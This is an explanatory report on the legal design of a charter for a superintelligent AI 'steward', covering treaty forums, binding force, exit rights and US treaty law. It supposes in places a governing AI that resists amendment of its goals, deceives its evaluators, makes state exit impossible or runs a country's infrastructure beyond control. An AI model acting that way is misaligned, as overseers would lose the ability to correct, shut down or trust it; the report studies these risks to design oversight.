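# Choosing the forum and legal instrument for chartering a superintelligent steward

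## What a charter for a governing AI would have to do

A superintelligence is an AI system that is substantially more capable than any person or human institution across a wide range of tasks. Some writers who expect such systems to arrive have asked whether one should hold public power, for instance to settle disputes between states, police dangerous technologies or check that governments keep their treaties. A steward is a superintelligence with authority to govern some or all global affairs on behalf of humanity. Its charter is the legal text that creates the steward's office, sets its powers and limits, and establishes who can change or end it.

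No government has proposed such a charter. The United States and China, whose companies and governments hold most frontier AI capability, have so far agreed only to talk. They announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second aim is close to the opposite of chartering an AI steward. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, as *Solutions for frontier AI safety* recounts, but neither can give orders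 to a state. Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked UN members to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports.

Most of the treaty drafts now in circulation would ban superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states limit the computing power that goes into any AI system and ban both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, would halt work towards superintelligence. Campaigners also call for a ban, including Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Anyone drafting a charter for a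 steward would therefore find very little recent text on how to use a superintelligence.

### Earlier ideas of a governing machine

The broadest of the earlier ideas is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. But nothing outside a bad singleton would correct it. A badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its rivals, or suffers invasion.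 A bad singleton has no rivals, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

A steward under a working charter would not be a singleton in this sense, because states could switch it off. It could not prevent threats to its own existence, and whichever states controlled the switch would hold supreme power. If states could not switch it off, the charter would have created a singleton, even if its articles set limits on the steward.

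In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a governing AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive contingent of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to handle the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Its goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that postpones the Singularity permanently.

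Goertzel said little about law and politics. He answered the complaint that a Nanny would require a world government by agreeing that it would, "sort of". In his view, either one party would install the machine without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now.

A more important complaint for a charter is that the designers may get the goals slightly wrong, and a machine built to protect its goals will resist when they try to amend them. Goertzel called this a tough problem with no perfect solution. He relied on giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread its instructions, but conceded that it might misread that goal too. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records a more general doubt from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all,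 of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building the weaker machine first would gain little time.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) feared a race between states to build the first AGI. In *Beyond MAD?*, they proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" for all UN members to ratify. Under a special UN agency, countries would jointly fund and build the world's first and only AGI, much as several of them built the International Space Station, and would treat it as a global public good. The treaty covers who builds the AGI and who benefits from it, but does not put the AGI in charge of anything.

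In case the world was not ready for that much cooperation, they suggested a watchdog agency with the same treaty as its operating charter, jurisdiction in every country, and legal authority to freeze or terminate unlawful AGI projects. They thought this agency was less likely than the joint project, because it is perhaps easier to bring people together to build something than to set up a group that tells everyone else what not to do. They also mentioned Goertzel's Nanny as a possible means of delay, with its own risks. The paper does not specify the terms on which any AI would hold office over states.

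### Five jobs for one text

A charter would have to supply those terms. The work comes to five jobs:

1. Create the office. International law recognises states and the organisations that states set up. It has no category for a machine in public office, so the text would have to establish a legal body, with a budget and human officials, through which the steward acts.
2. Confer powers. These might be narrow or general. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives three examples of a limited domain: resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks and verifying that states comply with treaties.
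3. Oblige states to comply. A steward's decision is only advice unless governments have promised to carry it out, as UN members promise in the UN Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council.
4. Decide who controls the steward's specification, the written goals and rules that developers train it to follow.
5. Provide for revision and shutdown. The text has to settle who can amend the mandate, suspend it or end it, and those people need the practical means to do so as well as the legal right.

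Four of these would be familiar to any lawyer who has helped set up an international organisation, but control of the specification is new. When states appoint a Secretary-General, no treaty determines that person's character. A steward's dispositions would come from its training, so whoever writes the specification also shapes how the steward interprets every other article of its charter.

By default, whoever runs the project that builds a governing AI controls it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, sets out the argument. The first project to build an AGI that does what its makers intend must decide what specification to align it to. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on how to interpret the specification and whether to change it. The board then controls the AGI and, by default,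 the later systems that the AGI helps to build. If progress from AGI to superintelligence is fast enough, the project gains such a large lead that nobody outside can check it. It is then a de facto world government without a charter, and would hand power back only if it chose to.

In a note it describes as work in progress, Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast, how prolonged and how concentrated the growth in capability is, and on the type of project. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can monitor and seize it. Other countries might restrain a project led by one government by threatening war or withholding components for chipmaking. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, since it could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain and more of the world's armed force.

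Even a milder version of the argument implies that the choice of forum helps determine who controls the specification. A charter that puts the building project under a UN agency gives that control to whatever body the UN's members set up to run the agency. If Washington and Beijing negotiate the charter between themselves, their two governments control the specification unless they agree to share it. If states start negotiating only after somebody has built the machine, they will have to ask the builder's board to give up control it already has. The charter therefore needs to settle the specification before the handover, the point at which the steward receives the computing power, access and authority that let it govern.

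### Would a well-drafted charter be enough?

Suppose the drafters do all five jobs competently. Rost asked whether the result could meet the standards people apply to other powerful unelected bodies, such as central banks. The paper considers a modest case, in which the system has a limited domain, human institutions keep authority over everything else and can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs periodic renewal. The paper also assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate. A proposal is inadequate if it fails any one of six conditions.

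| Condition | Question | Rost's result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers inspect it, question it and impose sanctions? | Fails at present; depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved at present; depends on technical progress |
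| Non-domination | Do the governed keep effective control over it? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Structural failure; better design may help |

In this scheme, a failure is structural if it persists however engineers build the system. Four of the six conditions fail structurally, and Rost thinks better institutional design cannot fix two of them, legitimacy and non-domination. Legitimacy is a problem because a superintelligence may reason in ways that people could not follow even with full access to its workings. Non-domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree under anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere, however kindly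 that power is used. Reforming oversight is the remedy for an ordinary institution, but it would not work here because the superintelligence's power comes from the gap in ability between it and people.

Drafting can do more to protect subsidiarity, the principle that authority should sit at the lowest level able to exercise it well. Rost describes three ways a limited mandate would grow. Legislatures, seeing good results, would delegate more. In a crisis, the steward would act beyond its powers, and governments would approve afterwards because the action had worked. The mandate would also spread from one field of policy to another because the boundaries between them are blurred. An independent body empowered to rule on the mandate's limits might slow this growth. The suggested way to provide resilience is to have several systems check one another, so that the failure of one does not bring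 down the rest.

If the charter's revision clause makes amendment easy, states can correct the drafters' mistakes, but they can also hand over powers to the AI one at a time. Making amendment hard prevents that gradual transfer but locks in the mistakes.

Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together. With a central bank, one check can hold when another is weak. A bank that explains its reasoning poorly still answers to a legislature whose members and staff can judge whether inflation is on target, and the government can still replace its governor. Every check on a superintelligence depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves, so the checks all weaken at the same time once the overseers lose that ability.

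Rost anticipates the objection that a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail conditions taken from democratic theory, and replies that the test isn't rigged, because the same six conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. The reply is fair, but it does less to defend the verdict on legitimacy, which follows almost directly from assuming that the system's reasoning is beyond human comprehension. Rost grants that if the real trouble is only a lack of tools for reading the system, the legitimacy failure becomes a technical problem. The argument is theoretical and concerns a machine that does not exist, and Rost directs an organisation that studies this kind of governance. Still, it gives a reasonable idea of how much to expect from the choice of forum. A better forum can improve limits, renewal and review, but it cannot make a steward comprehensible.

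### Forum, legal vehicle and the life of a treaty

States choose a forum and a legal vehicle separately, though people often confuse the two choices. The forum is the place where states negotiate and the rules that determine which states attend, which of them vote and what majority decides. The legal vehicle is the kind of instrument that results, which may be an amendment to an existing treaty, a new treaty, an executive agreement (which a US president can conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote) or a political commitment (a declared undertaking between governments that creates no legal obligation).

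A charter might require every party to cut the steward's power supply when a council of states orders it. If the charter is a treaty, a government that ignores the order breaks the law, and the duty survives a change of president. The same requirement in a joint statement by heads of government carries only political weight, so a successor can drop it without breaking any law.

The forum can matter just as much, even when the text is the same. States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and India blocked it there in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and adopted it the following month.

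That treaty also illustrates the stages most treaties go through. Negotiation produces a text, and adoption fixes its wording. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the rules on making treaties, an international conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption alone binds no state. If a treaty also requires ratification, signing it signals support and obliges a state only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the state's formal consent to the obligations, given once its domestic procedure is complete. The last stage is entry into force, the date from which the treaty binds the states that have accepted it. The text normally sets the condition for entry into force, often a number of ratifications. The test-ban treaty requires ratification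 by 44 listed states. The United States and China, both on the list, signed in September 1996 but have not ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is not in force.

### Three routes and three tests

States could create the steward's office by amending the UN Charter. Two thirds of the members would have to adopt the amendment, and two thirds would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The amendment would then bind every member.

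They could instead write a standalone treaty at a separate conference, with whatever membership, voting rules and conditions for entry into force they choose. It would bind only the states that ratify it.

The United States and China could instead strike a great-power bargain, agreeing on the main terms before other states negotiate. They could put their agreement into a treaty or a much weaker instrument, and then open it to all other states.

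Three tests can be used to compare forums and legal instruments. The first is speed, the time from the opening of talks to the day the charter binds the states it needs. What counts as fast depends on how soon a superintelligence might exist. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, told the UN that creating and ratifying an AGI treaty and setting up an accompanying system of global governance may take ten, twenty or more years. A charter that takes effect after the superintelligence exists would be too late to settle who controls the specification.

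Inclusiveness is the number of states, and the share of the world's population, with a real say in the charter's terms. Inviting states to sign a finished text adds little to it. Because the choice of forum also determines who controls the specification, states without a say in the negotiation may have no influence over how the steward behaves afterwards.

A charter has power to bind if the leading states owe legal duties under it and would still meet those duties when compliance becomes burdensome. A charter could lack this power even with more than a hundred parties. If the steward's data centres are in the United States and China, carrying out an order to shut it down would depend more on the cooperation of those two governments than on that of all the others combined.

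## What it means to bind a state: consent, non-parties and exit

A treaty can bind a state in four senses: the state may owe a legal duty, its own courts and agencies may have to apply that duty without a further political decision, leaving the treaty may be hard, and somebody may be able to stop a breach. Most treaties are binding in only one or two of these senses. A politician who promises a "binding" charter for a steward could mean any of them.

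The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 is a fair test of what a legal duty does by itself. Its parties, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact had no court, inspectors or penalties, and by 1939 all three had started wars of conquest. The judges at Nuremberg later relied on the pact to convict German leaders of waging aggressive war, but they could do so only because Germany had lost. A state that breaks a steward's charter to keep a superintelligence for itself might not be defeated, so its leaders might never face trial.

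The European Union's treaties have the strongest effect in domestic law. In 1963, in *Van Gend en Loos*, the European Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch importer could rely on the Treaty of Rome before a Dutch tribunal. National judges across the EU now set aside statutes that conflict with EU law. A government can't quietly ignore the treaties, because any firm may take it to court. It can still leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did in January 2020. Few other treaties have as much force in national courts, and whether a charter would have it in the United States or China depends on each country's law.

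The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty with no exit clause, is hard to leave. When North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, since the drafters had put exit clauses into comparable treaties, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the territory whatever their government did. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result by arguing that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea appears to have accepted that it was still bound, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee. But nobody made it comply with the treaty, and in 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that its officials were committing crimes against humanity.

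The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has stronger enforcement, at least on paper, because international inspectors check compliance and can report violations to the Security Council. But a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would withdraw after that one remaining day, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

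### Consent and the states outside

The Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980) sets out the general rules. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party may not use its own domestic law to justify breaking the treaty. If a national legislature refused to fund the steward's data centres after ratification, the state would be in breach even if the refusal was constitutional.

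The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. US officials accept many of its rules as customary law, which arises from what states generally do because they believe they are obliged to. China joined the convention in 1997.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Suppose 120 states ratify a charter, one with large data centres does not, and the steward then orders every government to close facilities above a certain size. The 120 must obey, but the outsider can keep its data centres open, and builders of unlicensed systems can move there.

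Articles 35 to 37 allow a state to take on particular duties or rights under a treaty without joining it. A non-party can accept a single duty if the parties intended to create one and it agrees expressly in writing. It might promise to return stolen copies of the steward's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model) and accept nothing else in the charter. Cancelling that duty would then normally require the consent of both sides. Rights are easier to give, because the law presumes that a non-party assents to them. A charter could let every state, party or not, bring complaints to the steward's overseers. If the parties meant that right to be irrevocable, they could not later withdraw it without the non-party's consent. This would give states that had no say in the negotiation some protection with little burden on the parties, though much less than a vote would.

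Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind non-parties if it becomes custom. This might eventually happen to a general rule, such as a ban on training AI systems in secret. It could hardly happen to a steward's individual orders, because custom consists of general rules and each order is addressed to a particular state at a particular time.

Treaties do affect non-parties in other ways. The Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court try a non-party's nationals for crimes committed on a party's territory. The UN Charter (United Nations, 1945) requires the organisation to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as peace and security demand. Almost every state is now a member, so this clause applies to very few. Charter amendments also bind members that voted against them, because those members accepted the amendment procedure when they joined.

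### Recognising a body without obeying it

In September 1948, members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, shot and killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. Israel was not yet a UN member. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for an injury to one of its agents. The Court's answer is the best authority available for the view that a new global institution can have standing towards states that never joined it.

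The UN Charter did not settle whether the UN was an international person, able to hold rights and duties and to bring claims. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice therefore reasoned from the UN's design and practice. The founders had given the UN organs and tasks of its own, and had required members to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The UN had since concluded treaties in its own name. The court held that it could explain all this only if the UN was an international person, but added that this did not make it a state, still less "a super-State".

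The judges then reasoned that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a body with "objective international personality", which non-members also had to accept. The Court therefore held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, even from a non-member, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the victim's. Israel joined the UN a month after the opinion and paid it $54,628 in 1950.

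The steward's lawyers would need four premises to use this against a state that had rejected the charter, and those premises vary a good deal in strength.

In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice held that fifty states, then the vast majority of the international community, could create an organization whose legal personality extended beyond its members. An amendment of the UN Charter would easily meet that standard. A standalone treaty with 60 parties, less than a third of today's states, would struggle to meet it, and a pact between the United States and China would have only two founders. Nothing in the opinion supports weighting states by power, though the Court set no minimum number, so a lawyer could still argue that the two most capable states count for more than their number.

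The argument also needs the steward to be capable of having legal personality. The opinion helps here, because the judges observed that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature depends on the community's needs. But drafters don't have to rely on that remark. If the charter sets up an ordinary international organisation and makes the steward its instrument, outsiders only have to recognise the organisation, and no court has to decide whether software can be a legal person.

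The Court also held that an organisation has, besides the powers written in its founding text, any others that are essential to its duties. That rule is sensible for a body run by officials who need to insure staff and sign leases, but a superintelligence with a mandate to "prevent catastrophic risks" could find many powers essential. Judge Krylov of the Soviet Union, who dissented on claims for victims, wanted the UN's rights to rest on the express consent of states. His caution suits a steward much better than the majority's rule. A charter could adopt it by stating that the steward has no implied powers, or that a human court must approve each one.

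The argument wrongly assumes that non-members would have to obey the steward. The Court assumed that the defendant state had already broken a duty and asked only who could bring the claim. It did not suggest that a non-member had to carry out UN decisions. Similarly, if a Brazilian firm sues a German in a German court, the judge accepts that the firm exists and can own property, but the German does not have to follow its board's resolutions. A non-member state might therefore have to pay for damage it unlawfully did to the steward's data centre, but Article 34 would leave it free to ignore the steward's instructions. Even the claim for damage would normally go through negotiation, because an international court can hear a case against a state only if that state consents.

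### Leaving

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording was a compromise, and a charter that said nothing about exit would reopen the dispute behind it. Helfer traces that dispute to two reporters for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed, with some exceptions, that a treaty without an exit clause lasts until all its parties agree to end it. Sir Humphrey Waldock sorted treaties by type, and would have let states leave a treaty that founds an international organisation but not one for disarmament or the maintenance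 of peace. A steward's charter could easily belong to both of these groups. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 56 has become customary law, which is the only way it could bind the United States.

The UN Charter has no provision for withdrawal, and Indonesia tested that omission during a dispute over Malaysia. Its foreign minister, Subandrio (1965), wrote to the Secretary-General on 20 January 1965 that Indonesia had decided to withdraw "at this stage and under the present circumstances" and was also leaving several UN agencies. He gave no notice period and dated the withdrawal to 1 January, almost three weeks before the letter. Nobody prevented it, and in December the General Assembly left Indonesia off the list of states that owed contributions.

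In September 1966, after a change of power in Jakarta, Indonesia sent a telegram announcing that it would "resume full cooperation" with the United Nations. Nine days later the General Assembly took note and its President invited Indonesia's delegates to take their seats, according to the UN's *Indonesia*. A new member would have had to apply and get past the Security Council. Indonesia seems to have been spared this because its membership was thought to have continued all along, as Schwelb (1967) suggests in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*. Lawyers can argue about whether this first withdrawal from the UN was a real exit, but for twenty months Indonesia did not take part and the UN had no means of making it do so.

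One government can leave many international bodies at once. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The full list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) contains 35 bodies outside the UN system and 31 within it.

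The memorandum's sixty-six withdrawals cover both treaties that allow exit and bodies that states do not belong to. The list includes the UN's climate change convention, which has an exit clause requiring a year's notice, but also the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which is an office of the Secretariat, and the International Law Commission, whose members sit as individual experts. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or to provide funding, as far as the law permits. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) called the practical impact harder to measure than the symbolic one, in part because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies. The memorandum did not affect membership of the UN itself, where the United States has a veto.

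Exits on this scale are unusual. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, states had left only 191, or 3.5 per cent, according to Helfer's figures. Those 191 treaties had 1,546 departures in total, so a treaty that loses one party often loses several. The low average is not very reassuring for a steward, because its charter has to keep both the United States and China as parties, and the United States has just shown that it will drop dozens of commitments after an eleven-month review.

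### The day before the handover

Suppose a charter is in force and every party has ratified it. It requires the state that hosted the steward's training to deliver the weights to an international body on 1 December. On 30 November that state's government orders its laboratories to keep them.

The law is almost entirely against the government. It is in breach of Article 26, and its order to the laboratories is no defence under Article 27. If it announces that it is leaving, its duties continue until the notice period ends, which is after 1 December. Even if the charter had not yet entered into force, the government would have had a duty not to defeat the charter's purpose, provided that entry into force was not unduly delayed.

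But none of these rules ensures that a government will hand over the weights. Article 60 lets the other parties respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty or, if they all agree, ending it. That would release them from their duties, but it would hardly punish a government that wanted the charter to collapse. They could also impose sanctions, withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten force, and how well those measures worked would depend on the parties' economic and military power. The government might be willing to endure them to have a superintelligence.

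A government might have good reason to refuse the handover, for example if late testing showed that the steward was deceiving its evaluators. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties excuses a party when circumstances change fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, and anyone who drafts a charter for a superintelligence will have foreseen that it might be unsafe. A government that withheld a dangerous steward could therefore be breaking the treaty. A better charter would make the handover conditional on agreed tests, judged by a panel of several states, so that a government with honest doubts could lawfully stop.

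Staging the commitments would help with the dishonest case. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the other governments lifted their main sanctions only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had dismantled centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. A charter could require states to deposit the weights with a joint body well before the steward gets any authority, so that a refusal comes early and does the others less harm. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can keep a copy of the weights it deposits, which Iran could not do with the uranium it shipped out.

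After the handover, a steward with enough computing power and access to national systems could instead supply the enforcement that treaties usually lack. It might find the hidden copy, shut down the machines running it and carry out its own decisions where officials refused. It could also make exit impossible. A state might give twelve months' notice under a valid exit clause and find at the end that the steward still ran its power grid. Both effects depend on what the steward can do and what the parties let it access. A steward that only verified compliance with other treaties, and controlled no infrastructure, would leave states about as free as they were before.

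The change would not affect all states equally. A government that hosts the steward's data centres might still be able to leave by sending in soldiers to cut the power, but a state that relied on the steward and hosted none of its hardware would have only the charter's exit clause. That clause would also depend on the steward's cooperation, which the Vienna Convention does not address because it governs treaties between states. The steward would not be a party to the charter, so the exit clause needs a matching instruction in the steward's specification and a working off-switch.

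### Consent to something nobody can leave

If a handover may be permanent, ordinary ratification looks like a weak basis for it. It is fair to hold a country to a treaty signed by an earlier government partly because the present government could leave and has chosen to stay. Without an exit, the original consent alone has to justify binding the country, including people not yet born. Permanence may also make ratification harder to secure. When Uruguay proposed at San Francisco in 1945 to forbid withdrawal from the UN, one argument against it was that many delegations might have trouble getting the UN Charter ratified at home if membership were permanent.

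Defenders of a permanent charter can reply that states have already used their normal procedures to join bodies with no exit clause, such as the UN and the World Health Organization. Few people would argue that a country needed a referendum to join the WHO. Helfer also reports that more than half of the security agreements in a random sample of treaties had no exit clause.

States have joined organizations whose treaties had no exit clause, but they could leave those organizations in practice. The Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states left the WHO around 1950, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. They later returned, paid part of their arrears and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. Governments could safely ratify such treaties because they knew that nobody would force them to stay. A steward might be able to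 force them, so their willingness to join the WHO is poor evidence of what they would accept in a charter.

Sales of territory are a better precedent for the defenders. Russia permanently gave up Alaska by an ordinary treaty in 1867, and the Vienna Convention does not let a state escape a boundary treaty by citing changed circumstances. But a sale is complete once the land changes hands, and both sides know what they have given up. A steward would keep making decisions that nobody had foreseen when states consented.

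Permanence also carries a legal risk. Article 53 voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. In 2022 the International Law Commission included the right of self-determination in a list of such norms. A people whose government had placed it under an AI that it could never remove would have a serious argument that the charter was void. No court has decided a similar case, and a ruling after the handover might have no practical effect.

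A charter could borrow stricter forms of consent that states have already used. Sweden amends its constitution by two identical votes of parliament with a general election in between, and a charter could require the same of every party. It could also lapse unless states renewed it. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty first agreed to it for 25 years and decided to make it permanent only in 1995. The American states ratified the Constitution, which has no exit clause, through specially elected conventions rather than ordinary legislation. Even so, they left open whether a state could secede, and only a civil war and an 1869 Supreme Court ruling established that none could do so on its own. If a charter may become impossible to leave, its text should make that clear before any state ratifies it, even though some states will then refuse to join.

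## What United States and Chinese law would require

A US president could commit the country to a steward's charter through any of four instruments. They range in difficulty from one that needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to one that needs no vote. In China, a committee of the legislature ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand whether it will.

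### The four American instruments

Article II of the US Constitution allows the president to make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 votes when all 100 are present. The president can then ratify the treaty or decline to. The House of Representatives does not vote on the treaty itself, but it does vote on any money or legislation the treaty needs. A ratified treaty binds the United States internationally, but *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley, 2009) explains that US courts directly enforce only those provisions that are "self-executing", meaning they work as law without a further act of Congress.

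A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993, when the Senate approved it by 61 votes to 38, too few for an Article II treaty. Opponents can usually block a bill in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate. NAFTA was exempt from that requirement because Congress had adopted special rules for trade agreements. Congress would have to adopt similar rules to exempt a charter.

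A president can make a sole executive agreement using only the office's constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress. Hathaway reports in *Presidential Power over International Law* that presidents acting alone make the vast majority of US international agreements, because over more than a century Congress has gradually given up its power over them. Many of those agreements rest on authority that Congress delegated in advance. No statute authorises a president to put an AI in public office, so a charter made this way would rest only on the president's own powers, which do not include spending money.

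The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known recent political commitment. The Obama administration never sent it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump abandoned it in May 2018 without needing anyone's approval.

| Instrument | Votes needed | Do US courts apply it? | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Only self-executing provisions, or a statute that implements the treaty | By notice under the exit clause; whether Congress can prevent this is unsettled |
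| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes, through the statute | By notice, though the power is disputed; only Congress can repeal the statute |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Rarely, and mainly when it settles financial claims | By notice on the agreement's own terms |
| Political commitment | None | No | By announcing it |

Even a treaty is less secure than the last column suggests, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without the Senate's consent. In 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. George W. Bush later left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on his own authority, and Trump did the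 same with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but a charter's supporters would want the same clause.

### A promise that Texas could ignore

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and that it had to review their convictions and sentences. One of them was José Ernesto Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder. President Bush told state courts in a memorandum to comply. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

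Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the ruling placed the United States under an international duty. But under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. The only remedy in the text for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The president could not make the ruling enforceable at home alone, since turning a promise of this kind into domestic law is up to Congress. Presidents may settle certain financial claims by executive agreement, but the Court called that power narrow and refused to extend it to reopening criminal cases. Texas executed Medellín that August. By then the United States had withdrawn from the protocol that gave the international court jurisdiction over such disputes.

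If a charter contained the same words and the steward ordered a company in Texas to stop training a dangerous model, no US court would enforce the order unless Congress had passed a law giving it effect. To fix this, Congress could pass such a law in advance, or the Senate could approve a charter that clearly made the steward's decisions enforceable in court. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Constitution would permit either approach.

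### May the federal government hand over binding power?

A lawyer defending such a charter would have to establish five things:

1. The federal government may make international agreements about AI.
2. It may promise other states that it will carry out decisions an international body has yet to make.
3. It may give those decisions the force of US law in advance, if it does so clearly.
4. The charter gives the body enough guidance.
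5. The body's decision-makers need not be US officials.

Hardly anyone would contest the federal government's power to make agreements about AI, although no treaty can override the Bill of Rights. Taking on duties owed only to other countries is also fairly safe legally. *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* (McGinnis 2009) argues that such duties raise no serious problem in domestic law, because elected politicians must still act on them and voters can hold those politicians responsible. Edward Swaine had questioned the distinction between international duties and domestic law in 2004, on the ground that international duties affect what the United States does even when its courts ignore them. McGinnis answers that many foreign actions affect the country without becoming its law. That is right about most international bodies, but it is less convincing for a steward that could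 switch off a disobedient country's computing power, because Congress might not dare to use its formal right to refuse.

Giving the steward's decisions direct force in US law is harder to defend. McGinnis observes that all the justices in Medellín seemed to assume Congress or the Senate could have given the international court's decisions such force. Scholars are more cautious. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, records that Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 for a presumption that such delegations are not self-executing, and that Julian Ku suggested in 2000 that judges should review them. Ku later wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) that he and Bradley both thought a firm rule against self-execution could deal with most delegations, though not all. For a charter, such a rule would leave Congress free to decide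 whether and how to carry out each kind of order.

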